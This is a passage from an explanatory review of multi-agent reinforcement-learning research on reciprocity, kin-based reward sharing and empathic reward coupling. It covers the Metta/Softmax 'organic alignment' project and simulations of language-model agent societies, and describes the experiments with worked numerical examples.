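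Baker also used two games in which agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody spends time clearing waste from a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Random reward shares raised the group's total reward in both games even though the shares were fully visible, so uncertainty was not necessary there. But that total doesn't show whether the agents were returning favours, because agents that clean or hold back regardless of what others do would also raise it.

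Li and colleagues argue that methods that mix agents' rewards, including Baker's, cannot reliably produce mutual cooperation in complex dilemmas. They also point out that Baker's agents never put a negative weight on another agent's payoff. In a later note, Baker reported that adding such hostile preferences made reputation emerge much more reliably. This fits the idea that an agent learns to judge its partners when some of them might wish it harm.

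### Rewarding imitation

A year before Baker's study, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, had taken a more direct route. They trained selfish agents, which they called innovators, alongside imitators. An imitator received its ordinary reward plus a bonus, scaled to the size of its other rewards, based on

−(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)².

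The imitator's bonus is highest when it is exactly as nice as the innovator. In a two-player game, Coins, each player gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes the other player lose 2. One measure of niceness subtracts a point for each such theft and gives older thefts less weight. Suppose that weight falls by 10 per cent a step, and the innovator has stolen one coin now and another ten steps ago. Its niceness is then about −1.35. An imitator that has stolen nothing has a niceness of 0, so its penalty, the squared difference between the two, is about 1.8 before scaling. If it steals one coin back, the penalty drops to about 0.1. The bonus therefore rewards the imitator for retaliating as well as for being kind.

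The other version learns what counts as nice, using a network that estimates how much each of the innovator's actions raises or lowers the imitator's expected future reward. In Coins, the network gave the theft of a coin an average score of −0.35 and harmless actions a score near zero. This response is more refined than the others so far in this reference, because it depends on the size of the benefit. It also depends on what an action could be expected to do, so the innovator gets less credit for a lucky accident.

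Both versions made the selfish innovators cooperate more. In Cleanup, with one innovator and four imitators, the innovator periodically set off to clear waste and several imitators joined in. Imitators that only copied the innovator's typical actions did no better than agents that were all trained selfishly. The imitators had to respond during the game for the innovator to learn that kindness benefited it. In Coins, however, neither version matched an earlier method that switched sharply between a cooperative and a selfish strategy, perhaps because sharp responses are easier to learn from.

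### Giving reward away

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, let each agent give away 10 points of its own reward along with its ordinary move, but did not reward agents for being kind. They mostly studied the Stag Hunt, in which two players who both hunt get 2 points each and a player who forages always gets 1. Anyone who hunts alone loses 2, 6 or 10 points, depending on the version. Unlike cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, hunting is the best reply to a partner who hunts, but it is risky. When the loss is 6 points, hunting has a higher expected reward than foraging only if the partner is more than 87.5 per cent likely to hunt.

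Wang and colleagues trained agents 1,024 times for each game and counted how often they ended up at the best joint outcome:

| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, lone hunter loses 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Stag Hunt, lone hunter loses 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Stag Hunt, lone hunter loses 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Three players, loss of 6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four players, loss of 6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
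| Ten repeated rounds, loss of 6 | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| Assurance, a safer coordination game | 56.8% | 63.3% |

Gifts helped most where hunting alone was most dangerous, but about four in five runs there still ended badly. In the low-risk version, gifts appeared to do slight harm, though the difference could be due to chance. They had no effect in two games, Pure Coordination and Bach or Stravinsky, where every stable outcome was equally good for the pair and agents always reached one.

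Wang and colleagues proved that a trained agent in a one-round game gives nothing in a stable outcome, because it always scores higher by keeping its points. They argue that early gifts reduce the risk of hunting. But the receiver keeps a gift whether it hunts or forages, so in a single round the gift does not raise the score for hunting relative to foraging. Its effect must come from changing how learning proceeds. These gifts are also poor evidence of gratitude, because agents in the one-round games had no memory and so could not have repaid one.

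### Learning how a partner adapts

More recent work does not use shared rewards, bonuses for matching or gifts. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues trained selfish agents to account for their partners' learning. Two agents play a series of games. An ordinary learner remembers only the current game and adjusts its behaviour between games. A learning-aware agent remembers the entire series and tries to maximise its total payoff over it, so an early favour gets credit if it makes the partner more helpful later.

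These agents first learned to extort ordinary learners. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, helping takes one unit from the helper and gives the other agent two. Suppose A returns 80 per cent of B's favours and never helps otherwise. If B always helps, it gets 0.6 units a round on average, and A gets 1.2. If B never helps, both get nothing. B therefore learns to help, even though A gets twice as much.

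Extortion works less well against another extorter. Suppose, to simplify, that B also returns 80 per cent of favours and helps only in return for a favour. Each time A receives a favour, it can expect the run of mutual help that follows to bring it about 3.3 units in total if it returns 80 per cent of B's favours, and 5 units if it returns all of them. Each agent now has a reason to return favours more reliably. Meulemans and colleagues found the same shift in training, where two agents that had learned to extort ordinary learners became cooperative when they trained against each other.

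Learning-aware agents that trained only with one another could not escape mutual defection. When they also trained with ordinary learners, they helped one another and went on extorting the ordinary learners, although nobody told them which kind they were facing. In a two-player version of Cleanup, they got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning but divided the work more evenly among themselves.

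In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed the division between ordinary and learning-aware agents. All their learners were selfish, and each had a small neural network that could use the whole history of a 100-round game. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies with random probabilities of helping after each possible outcome. It had to work out from its partner's moves what kind of partner it had.

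Weis and colleagues tried two training methods, and both led to cooperation. The agents ended up defecting when the researchers told them what kind of partner they had, and also when the researchers removed the varied fixed partners from training.

They then studied the process in stages. An agent trained only against random fixed strategies learned to identify its partner and adapt within a single game. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two such extorters trained together, each pushed the other towards helping. This last step worked with one training method, but with the other, some pairs later went back to defecting.

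Baker's agents and those of Weis and colleagues both needed varied partners, and had to infer what each partner was like from its behaviour, though only Baker mixed the agents' rewards. An agent that already knows what its partner will do has no reason to change its mind after a favour.

### Would the agents help if they got nothing back?

The selfish innovators in Eccles and colleagues' study are the clearest example of prudent exchange. After an innovator had learned to clean the river among four imitators, the researchers put several copies of it together without any imitators and let them continue learning. Their contributions quickly fell, which indicates that the innovator had been cleaning because cleaning brought a return.

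Learning-aware agents behave similarly near the end of a relationship. Meulemans and colleagues trained agents that got ordinary learners to help early in a series of prisoner's dilemma games, then exploited them towards the end. A grateful agent would keep helping at that stage, since it would have received the most help by then.

Baker's results don't show whether agents would help when they know that no later round can repay them, because the agents never knew when a game would end. Test games lasted exactly ten rounds, but in training any round could have been the last. Baker notes that a learner facing a tit-for-tat player in a game of fixed length learns to help until the final round and then stop. Weis and colleagues fixed their games at 100 rounds, but this is not a much better test. They chose that length because their small networks would treat it much like an endless game, so an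 agent that helped in round 100 might not have recognized it as the last round.

In all of these prisoner's dilemmas, an agent sees only what its partner did, so it has no way to distinguish a partner that will not repay from one that cannot. A helpless partner would look like a defector, and Baker's agents would probably stop helping it. To run the test properly, the designers would have to let agents see that a former helper had lost the ability to act, and include some helpless partners in training so that agents could learn what that meant.

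The imitators might well repay a favour in a round they know is the last, since their bonus for matching the innovator's niceness applies in every round. But their designers built that response into the reward. The repayment would also fade if the innovator could no longer help, because old favours count for less in the niceness score over time.

Baker's method also complicates the last-round test. Agents trained this way may have learned that a favour is a sign of shared reward. If B is unsure whether it has a stake in A's payoff, repaying A in the final round can still raise B's expected reward, even without gratitude. Baker reports informally that agents with selfish rewards generally did better when told that their view of the matrix was unreliable, which suggests that this kind of doubt affects their behaviour.

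For a fair last-round test, the experimenter would therefore have to include games with announced endings in training and show B accurately that each agent is rewarded only for its own payoff. If B then repaid A more often than it helped an agent that had done nothing for it, neither the prospect of a later favor nor a possible share in A's payoff could explain the difference.

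## Shared reward as a stand-in for kinship: the Metta project

Baker's agents had a stake in one another's success only during training, and a random draw decided how large it was. Animals have a lasting stake in the success of their relatives, who share many of their genes. The Metta project tries to give artificial agents something similar by making each agent's reward depend partly on how well its "kin" do. Metta is the Pali word for loving-kindness. The project, which publishes its code as Metta AI, proposes that social dynamics "akin to love in biological systems" are crucial for building general AI that cooperates. It also expects them to help with alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue aims that are good for people.

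The idea comes from David Bloomin, a software engineer who worked at Google, Facebook and Asana in their early years. In his talk *Metta Learning: Love Is All You Need*, he says that kin-selection theory inspired the reward sharing. He wants agents to face the whole range from cooperation to competition. Agents that only compete tend to reach a point where none of them can do better by changing its strategy alone, and then they stop learning, but those that share some of each other's rewards have to keep working out what the others will do.

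Bloomin now writes with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear founded Softmax, the research lab that maintains Metta's simulated world. TBPN Digest's *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025) reports that the lab had no near-term business model. Softmax's *Align to flourish* describes the lab's central idea, "organic alignment", in which individuals who depend on each other come to share the goal of the whole group's flourishing. Liver and muscle cells, for example, do different jobs but both keep the body alive.

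Softmax contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. That works until the person or the rules are wrong, and Softmax argues that such errors become more likely as the AI grows more intelligent than whoever directs it. The lab first aims to train agents that can align with each other in small groups. It hopes these groups will then act as members of larger groups, and that the agents will eventually align with people in the same way.

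### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how natural selection can favour help between relatives. A gene that makes an animal help its sister can spread even if the helper loses by it, because the sister may carry the same gene. Selection favours the help when

*rb* > *c*,

where *r* is how closely the two are related, and *b* and *c* are again the benefit and the cost. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, half-siblings 1/4 and first cousins 1/8. Suppose an animal can give up one unit of food to provide a relative with three. For a full sibling, *rb* is 1.5, so selection favours the gift. For a cousin it is only about 0.4, and the benefit would have to be more than eight times the cost.

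Hamilton's rule describes which genes spread, and an animal that helps a relative need not gain anything itself. A bird that feeds its sister has less food. With reward sharing, however, the helper's own reward rises when its relative does well.

### Energy, attacks and kinship in the grid world

In the game that Metta AI describes, agents move around a grid and see only the squares near them. They harvest diamonds, convert them into energy at charger stations and use the energy at a "heart altar" to earn reward. Every action uses energy. An agent can attack another, which freezes the victim for a while and lets the attacker steal its resources. Agents can also raise a shield that absorbs attacks but drains energy. They can share energy or resources, and leave markers to communicate.

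Metta AI's *MettaGrid Environment* gives more exact rules. Each use of the altar takes a fixed amount of energy and adds one unit of reward, and a successful attack cuts the victim's energy to zero. Under a later set of rules on the same page, agents make batteries from ore. A heart takes three batteries, and a laser weapon takes two batteries and some ore, so an agent that makes a laser uses two of the three batteries it would need for a heart.

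The same documentation lists the transfer action, which would let agents share resources, as "currently not implemented". An agent in this version could therefore help its kin only indirectly, for example by leaving ore for them or not attacking them. The project archived this version in April 2026 and may have added sharing elsewhere.

The project describes three ways to assign kinship. The program can draw a random kinship score for every pair of agents, divide the agents into teams whose members are all equally related, or arrange them in larger families, clans or hives. Metta AI expects agents to coordinate with close kin, negotiate with distant kin and compete with strangers.

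Its description doesn't give a formula for the shared reward. The simplest would be ordinary reward sharing, with the kinship score as A's weight on B's reward. Suppose B has run out of energy while carrying diamonds that would earn it three units of reward. A can give B enough energy to reach a charger, but that energy would have earned A one unit:

| Kinship score | A's own loss | A's share of B's gain | Change in A's reward |
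|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | +2 |

A gains from the rescue when the score is above one third, as in Hamilton's rule. If the program drew scores evenly between 0 and 1, A would rescue about two thirds of the agents it met. If the program instead gave close family 0.5 and the rest of the clan 0.25, A would rescue its close family but help the rest only when the benefit was more than four times the cost.

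Theft complicates this. Suppose A can spend the same one unit of energy to rob the stranded B and use the diamonds itself. A then gains two units, and B is no worse off than if A had walked past. At any kinship score below 1, A earns more by robbing B than by rescuing it. Hamilton's rule compares helping only with doing nothing, so designers who rely on it have to check what else their agents could do.

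The project's description also mentions mate selection as a future plan. Agents would give something up to share each other's future rewards, so each would look for a partner likely to earn a lot, and others would gain by appearing capable. Metta AI hopes that agents would become more intelligent as they competed to appear capable and to detect when others were pretending. Mate selection would also bring the project closer to love as defined here, because agents would choose their own partners instead of having the program assign them. Neither the MettaGrid documentation nor Softmax's later descriptions of its games include mate selection, so the project has probably not built it.

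### What happened when agents shared reward by genetic similarity

Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel have tested a kinship-based reward directly. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each agent a list of numbers to serve as its genes. The similarity of two agents, *h*, is the fraction of positions at which their lists match. When A and B play, A's reward is

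A's payoff + *h* × B's payoff.

Their example has one agent with the genes 1, 1, 1, 1 and another with 1, 1, 1, 0, which gives a similarity of 3/4. Applied to the payoff table used earlier, where helping takes one unit and provides three, this changes the rewards to:

| | B helps | B does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | A gets 3.5, B gets 3.5 | A gets 1.25, B gets 2.25 |
| **A does not help** | A gets 2.25, B gets 1.25 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

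A now gets 1.25 more by helping, whatever B does, so there is no longer a social dilemma. In general, helping changes A's reward by *hb* − *c*, which is positive exactly when Hamilton's rule holds with *h* in place of *r*. This behaviour looks more like care. It isn't gratitude, because A will help a close relative that has never helped it.

Rosseau and colleagues tested the reward on two networks of Q-learners that considered only the present round. The first network had 64 agents, one for each possible combination of six genes with two variants each. Every agent played every other. Agents could recognise each opponent but could not see its genes or remember its past actions, so they had to learn by trial and error how to treat each one.

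Agents learned to help opponents whose similarity to them exceeded *c*/*b*. When *c*/*b* is one third, this rule implies that each agent should help the 41 others that match it in at least three positions, refuse the seven that match in one or none, and be indifferent to the 15 that match in two. When the researchers removed the shared reward and trained agents on their own payoffs, all of them defected.

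The experiment shows that agents can learn whom to help without seeing anyone's genes. It is weaker evidence that kinship produces cooperation, because the researchers built Hamilton's rule into the reward. Their measure of similarity also gives higher values than biological relatedness, which counts only how much more alike two individuals are than random members of the population. Two random agents in this network match in about half their positions, but a biologist would put their relatedness at about zero.

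Agents in the second network could not tell their opponents apart, so they had to treat them all alike. Animals that can't tell others apart can still help mainly relatives if they stay near their birthplace, because their neighbours are then often kin. Rosseau and colleagues modelled this with eight communities of eight agents. All agents in a community had the same genes, and each agent had nine neighbours on average.

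Suppose a link between two agents from different communities is a tenth as likely as a link within one. An average agent then has five neighbours with its own genes and four from other communities, and its average similarity to all nine is about 0.75. Helping should raise its reward once the benefit is about 1.3 times the cost. If all links are equally likely, the agent has one neighbour from its own community, the average similarity falls to 0.49, and the benefit must be about twice the cost.

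In the simulations, agents cooperated more when they had fewer links outside their community, when the benefit was larger and when they shared rewards. Some cooperated even when they were rewarded only for their own payoff, so shared reward cannot explain all of the cooperation.

Both experiments use very simple agents and a single choice between helping and refusing. *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula*, a 2022 workshop abstract, already described the same reward and two network games. Rosseau and colleagues still leave to future work a richer world in which agents would gather food, fight and reproduce. They suggest that agents of type A might share 60 per cent of their genes with types B and C, while B and C share only 20 per cent with each other. If food became scarce, B and C might fight, and A might mediate between them or side with one of them.

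Shared reward can also make agents cooperate less. In the simulated hunts of *Sharing Rewards Undermines Coordinated Hunting* (2022), selfish predators learned to coordinate reliably. Sharing led to free-riding and stopped helping once groups grew beyond a small size. For example, suppose four hunters divide a catch worth 12 units equally, and one hunter's effort raises the chance of a catch by 20 percentage points. The effort adds 2.4 units to the group's expected catch but only 0.6 to the hunter's own share. If it takes one unit of energy, the hunter gains by leaving the work to others. The Brussels formula avoids this particular problem because an agent receives its whole payoff plus part of its relatives' payoffs.

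### What Softmax has published

By late 2026 Softmax had released essays, code and games, but its website reported no measurements of whether kinship scores make agents care for one another. Softmax's *Essays and research* lists its writing, including two October 2026 essays by Bloomin and Shear, one on where trust in AI systems comes from and the other on the main approaches to alignment. It describes none of the listed pieces as an experimental report.

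One of them, *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), does contain some data. It compares how language models answer an online poll that divided people over whether pressing the blue button was generous or foolish. Agarwal cautions that the results are not conclusive. The poll is also hypothetical, so answering it involves no sacrifice.

Softmax has also built a set of games to measure cooperation. The games, described in *The Alignment League Benchmark*, score agents as a team. In the first, Cogs vs Clips, agents gather resources and defend a colony, and can communicate only through movements and a few symbols, such as a heart. The benchmark assigns agents to teams at random and checks which of them raise their teams' scores. If teams average 100 points but those with a certain agent average 110, that agent is probably a good teammate.

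Such a score measures how useful an agent is, which is different from how much it cares about its teammates. An agent can raise its team's score by finding ore quickly, without giving anything up for the others. Even an agent that makes sacrifices may do so for the team score, in which it has a share. The page announcing the benchmark gives no results.

Softmax now offers a set of game leagues in which people and their coding agents compete and cooperate, according to its page *Train, eval, test, repeat*. The lab still states organic alignment as its mission and says it studies how agents learn when to share goals. The page does not mention kinship or shared reward.

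### Does shared reward amount to care?

Supporters of Softmax's approach can point out that evolution produced parental love by giving parents a genetic stake in their children. The lab claims more broadly that organic alignment is the form of alignment evolution has found most often. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment first, intelligence later*, presenting what he calls "our view", argues that any fixed description of good behaviour will eventually fail in situations its designers did not foresee. He concludes that an AI will be safe only if it "chooses to care about us".

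Another LessWrong post, *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*, questions the argument from evolution because natural selection cannot produce top-down designs, so the frequency of organic alignment in nature is weak evidence that the alternatives are worse. The body is also an unusually favourable example, since its cells have nearly identical genes, and even there cooperation sometimes fails. Shear acknowledges such failures in an exchange the post quotes, saying that failures of organic alignment look like cancer and failures of hierarchical alignment look like coups. He adds that a body also needs an immune system to intervene when cells stop cooperating.

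The post's main question is whether agents would adopt cooperative values deeply or only as a means to something else. An agent that helps because it gets a share of its partner's reward may stop when the sharing stops, and a Q-learner like those in Brussels almost certainly would. An agent with a similarity of 3/4 to a partner that always helps learns that helping is worth 3.5 and refusing 2.25. If the sharing ends, helping brings only 2. With the correction size of 0.1 used earlier, the agent's estimate for helping falls below 2.25 after 18 rounds, and it starts to refuse.

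This does not settle the question, because a similar argument would make parental love a form of self-interest. Parents love their children because doing so helped their ancestors' genes to spread, but many love adopted children, who do not help spread those genes. Similarly, reward no longer changes an agent's behaviour once training stops, and by then the agent may have learned to pursue reward, to repeat certain helpful acts, or to do whatever its partner needs. *What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI* argues that training on observed behaviour is extremely unlikely to pick out a system that wants to behave well from all the systems that only act as if they do.

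An experiment could distinguish these possibilities. Suppose A and B have long had a kinship score of 0.5, which B can see. The experimenter stops B's training so that B cannot unlearn its helpfulness, then tells B that the score is now zero and makes A unable to return favours. As with announced last rounds, B's training must have included some changes of score, but not the end of any long relationship, because that would have taught B to abandon old partners.

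The experimenter also needs to know whether B responds to lost rewards at all, and can find out by announcing that one of the altars no longer pays. A new kind of problem shows whether B has learned more than a fixed routine. If B has only ever helped by handing over energy, for instance, A could be trapped behind a wall that B has to clear. The three explanations predict different results:

| What B has learned | Gives energy to A after the score drops to zero | Uses the altar that no longer pays | Clears the wall for A |
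|---|---|---|---|
| To pursue its own reward | No | No | No |
| To repeat helpful acts | Yes | Yes | No |
| To care for A | Yes | No | Yes |

The experimenter should run the same tests with C, a stranger whose kinship score was always zero. If B helps C as readily as it helps A, B may care about others in general, but the shared reward has not given it a lasting attachment to A.

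## Helping that arises when one agent's distress affects another

The Metta project and the Brussels experiments gave agents a stake in each other's success through kinship scores or shared genes. Another way to create such a stake is to let one agent's hunger disturb another. People often feel distressed when they see somebody suffer, and this can move them to help even when they lose something by helping. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) examined what it would take for simple learning agents to do the same, by comparing agents that could see a partner's need with agents that were affected by it.

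Their agents have simulated bodies that need food. Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its internal conditions, such as temperature, within the range it can survive. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent earns reward by bringing its internal state closer to a healthy set point. The distance from the set point is called the drive, *D*, and

reward = β × (*D* before the step − *D* after the step),

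where β only sets the scale.

In two of the three worlds that Yoshida and Man built, the set point is an energy of 0 and the drive is the energy squared. An agent with an energy of −0.5 has a drive of 0.25. A meal that adds 0.1 raises its energy to −0.4 and lowers its drive to 0.16, which earns 9 points when β is 100. The same meal earns only 1 point for an agent at −0.1. An agent already at 0 loses 1 point by eating it, because energy above the set point also counts as a deviation.

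### One agent with food and one without

The first world is modelled on experiments by the primatologist Frans de Waal, in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one of them could reach it. One agent, the Possessor, has food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it to the other agent, the Partner, which can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At each step, a High agent that gets no food has a 10 per cent chance of falling to Low, and then stays Low until it eats. The game ends if either agent remains Low for ten steps.

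Yoshida and Man trained four kinds of Possessor. The first had information only about its own energy and earned reward only for that. The second could also observe the Partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. The third could not observe it, but the Partner's drive was added to its own at half strength, which they call affective empathy:

coupled drive = own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive.

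The fourth kind had both. Coupling changes the Possessor's reward but not its energy, so a hungry Partner never makes it weaker.

In this world the drive is about 0.05 when an agent's energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low. Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner Low. If the Possessor eats, neither changes. If it passes the food, the Partner's drive falls by 2.94, but the Possessor takes a 10 per cent risk that its own drive will rise by as much, which is 0.29 on average. With β at 1, the expected results of the next step are:

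| | Possessor eats | Possessor passes the food |
|---|---|---|
| Change in its own drive | 0 | +0.29 |
| Change in the Partner's drive | 0 | −2.94 |
| Reward without coupling | 0 | −0.29 |
| Reward with coupling | 0 | +1.18 |

The Possessor benefits from passing the food only when the agents' states are coupled. The coupling strength of 0.5 acts as a weight on the other agent's welfare, and any weight above 0.1 would be enough here because the Possessor gives up so little by helping. If both agents are Low, eating yields 2.94 and passing yields 1.47, so even a coupled Possessor should feed itself first.

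Yoshida and Man trained each kind of Possessor 20 times. Those without coupling rarely passed food, whether or not they could see that the Partner was hungry. If the Partner never receives food, the game ends after about 15 steps on average. Coupled Possessors kept both agents alive for long periods in games capped at 2,000 steps.

Once the states were coupled, Possessors that could see the Partner's energy fed the Partner more selectively, when it was Low. Those that could not see it fed the Partner more often than necessary. This is a reasonable strategy because, given the figures above, a well-fed Possessor should pass food whenever the chance that the Partner is Low exceeds about one in nine.

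### Carrying food to a partner

In the second world, the Partner sits at one end of a row of five positions and the food is at the other. The Possessor has to collect the food, carry it across and hand it over. A round trip takes ten actions and uses 0.03 units of energy, while a meal restores 0.1. Agents use energy at the same rate whether they move or rest. A well-fed Possessor therefore gives up little except time by helping, but without coupling it still let the Partner starve.

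In the third environment, both agents move around a two-dimensional field and either can feed the other. An agent can't move when its energy falls below −0.7, and random accidents sometimes immobilise a healthy one. An immobile agent depends on its partner for food. Yoshida and Man show a coupled agent fetching a food pellet for an immobile partner, which then starts moving again. Agents without coupling did not learn to help here either.

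Coupling therefore produced helping in all three worlds, with or without observation, and observation alone never did. However, Yoshida and Man report results for only one coupling strength and never tested cases where helping required a large sacrifice.

Observation fails to produce helping in the first world because of the reward. Yoshida and Man show that eating is always best for the Possessor's own homeostasis, so seeing the Partner's hunger gives it no reason to do anything else. The Partner's death ends the game for both, but a selfish Possessor still has no reason to prevent it. An agent that stays at its set point earns nothing from one step to the next, so it loses nothing when the game stops.

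The third world is a better test of observation because an agent might later need its partner to rescue it. But an accident struck each agent only about once in 2,000 steps, and the learners discounted later rewards by 1 per cent per step, so a reward 300 steps away counted for about 5 per cent of an immediate one. Observers might learn to help if they needed each other more often.

The coupled reward is the Possessor's own reward plus half of the Partner's. This is a form of reward sharing, so the dispute over whether shared reward amounts to care applies here too. The behaviour is still closer to care than most of the earlier examples, because these Possessors fed a Partner that could never repay them. Baker's agents would probably treat a helpless partner as a defector. The Possessors showed no gratitude, because the Partner had done nothing for them. They also had only one possible partner,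 so their help is not evidence of attachment to a particular individual.

### Reading a partner's expression

Yoshida and Man gave the coupled agents direct access to the Partner's internal state, a kind of access no animal has to another. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), they replaced it with an outward expression, a set of five numbers that depends on the agent's energy in the same way for both agents. The Possessor learns a decoder that infers its own energy from its own expressions, then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression.

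They tested this in the first two worlds. The table shows how many steps both agents survived, on average, in the row of five positions:

| How the Partner's expression reached the Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observed directly, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Decoded and observed, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Decoded and coupled | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
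| Decoded and coupled, expression also observed | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Decoded, coupled and observed | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at the set point and never eats dies after about 333 steps, so the Possessors without coupling must have given it almost no food. A Partner would need at least 74 meals to survive for 2,812 steps.

Even an untrained decoder, which turns expressions into more or less arbitrary numbers, kept the agents alive longer than observation did. Yoshida and Man did not expect this effect and did not see it in the first world. They suggest that it arises in the second world because energy varies continuously there. An arbitrary decoder still gives different readings for a hungry Partner and a well-fed one, and in some runs the difference may happen to reward feeding.

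### Other agents with built-in empathy

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, built similar worlds for a hand-written agent that plans ahead instead of learning. This agent lost more by helping. In the one-step version, passing the food instead of eating it lowered the agent's final energy from 0.79 to 0.54 and raised its partner's by the same amount, from 0.19 to 0.44. The agent passed the food only when the coupling strength was above about 0.91.

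In a corridor version, the coupled agent fetched food and delivered it at step 9 of 18. It stopped helping when Sanyal switched off the coupling or supplied a false value for the partner's energy. But when energy was harder to maintain, no coupling strength up to 1 saved the partner in time.

Sanyal emphasises that the agent scores its plans only by its own predicted internal state, with no separate term for the partner's welfare. But one of the four quantities in that score is the coupled distress, so the partner's shortage of energy directly affects the score. As Sanyal acknowledges, observation alone could not have led this agent to help, because the partner's state could not affect the score without coupling.

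In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues use Yoshida and Man's result to argue more broadly that agents which can be damaged and die will tend to develop care, because their long-term survival depends on others. The result supports only part of this claim, because Yoshida and Man's agents were already vulnerable but let their partners starve until the designers added the coupling.

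Christov-Moore and colleagues also describe an agent that tries to keep as many future movements and situations open as possible. When its model of the world included a pet, it gave up some of its own freedom to let the pet move more. Nobody had told it to help, but the pet's freedom had value to it because the pet's situations counted among those it was trying to keep open.

Two other projects from 2025 look for empathy in how an agent represents others. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* describes agents that have a built-in motive to avoid harm and use their own experience to imagine how an action would affect others. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) trained small networks on a cooperative game and found internal patterns that responded both to an agent's own distress and to its partner's. The networks were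 trained by supervised learning, meaning they learned to reproduce the answers in their training examples, so the patterns are weak evidence about why an agent would choose to help.

### Relieving distress or helping the partner

A coupled agent feeds its partner because doing so lowers its own drive. If it could lower the drive just as well by avoiding the partner, it might do that instead. Wyrick notes that people overwhelmed by another person's pain sometimes react this way to reduce their own discomfort.

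Psychologists distinguish being distressed by another person's distress from feeling concern for that person. The review *Distress and empathy* calls the first personal distress, described as feeling alarmed, worried or upset, and the second empathy, described as feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender. It concludes that personal distress seems to motivate people to reduce their own discomfort, while empathy may motivate them to reduce the other person's need. By these definitions, what Yoshida and Man call affective empathy is closer to personal distress.

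The two motives predict different behaviour when leaving is easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes a 1981 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues. Students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks and could offer to take her place. Some could leave if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials. The experimenters also varied empathy by making Elaine's values and interests seem either similar to the student's own or very different.

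Students with little empathy for Elaine were less willing to help when they could leave, but those with more empathy tended to help whether or not they could leave. In a later experiment where the shocks were to be clearly painful, even students who reported a lot of empathy behaved as if they were protecting themselves. Critics also point out that people with strong empathy may expect to keep thinking about the victim after they leave, so helping could still be the best way to relieve their own distress.

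In Yoshida and Man's experiments, the Possessor cannot escape the effect of the Partner's distress. In the first world, it can only eat the food or pass it. In the other two, it can walk away, but the Partner's drive affects it just as strongly at any distance. Letting the Partner die brings no relief, because the Possessor earns reward only when its drive falls, and the game ends before that can happen. Both motives predict helping when there is no escape, so the results cannot distinguish between them.

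Sanyal's agent may have passed the food to lower its own "arousal", one of the four quantities in its score. At a coupling strength of 0.95, passing the food scored higher than eating it only because passing left the agent with lower arousal. On the other three quantities, passing did no better or slightly worse.

To test for escape, an experimenter could make coupling work only while the Possessor can see the Partner, and add a screen that the Possessor can close. Suppose closing the screen takes one step, as passing food does. In the numerical example above, feeding the Partner gives a reward of 1.18, while closing the screen gives 1.20 because it removes the Partner's entire contribution to the drive. The Possessor would also have to keep feeding the Partner but would need to close the screen only once. A learner trained on this reward should therefore close the screen and let the Partner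 starve.

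## Mutual help and survival in societies of language-model agents

Yoshida and Man built concern for a partner into their agents' reward as a number. A designer can give language-model agents such concern by describing it in a paragraph of English. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, wrote four paragraphs, each describing a moral character. They gave each paragraph to two agents, then let the eight agents hunt, gather and have children to see whose descendants would survive.

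### Four characters in a hunting world

The universal agent cares about everyone, including those who have hurt it, and never robs or fights. The reciprocal agent helps others who treat it fairly, and may retaliate against those who don't. The kin-focused agent cares only for its relatives and will rob or kill outsiders for their sake. The selfish agent wants a long life and many children, but gives the children nothing. By the definitions used here, the universal agent's character is a form of care, and the reciprocal agent's is closest to gratitude.

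Each agent starts with 20 health points, loses some as time passes, and dies at zero or of old age. Collecting a plant is safe and restores 3 points, but an animal injures a hunter who misses. According to the agents' instructions, an animal is worth about 13 points and usually takes about four hunters to kill in one round. Whoever strikes the last blow gets all the meat, so the others depend on that agent to share it. An equal split among four gives each just over 3 points, about as much as one plant, so hunting together matters most when plants run out.

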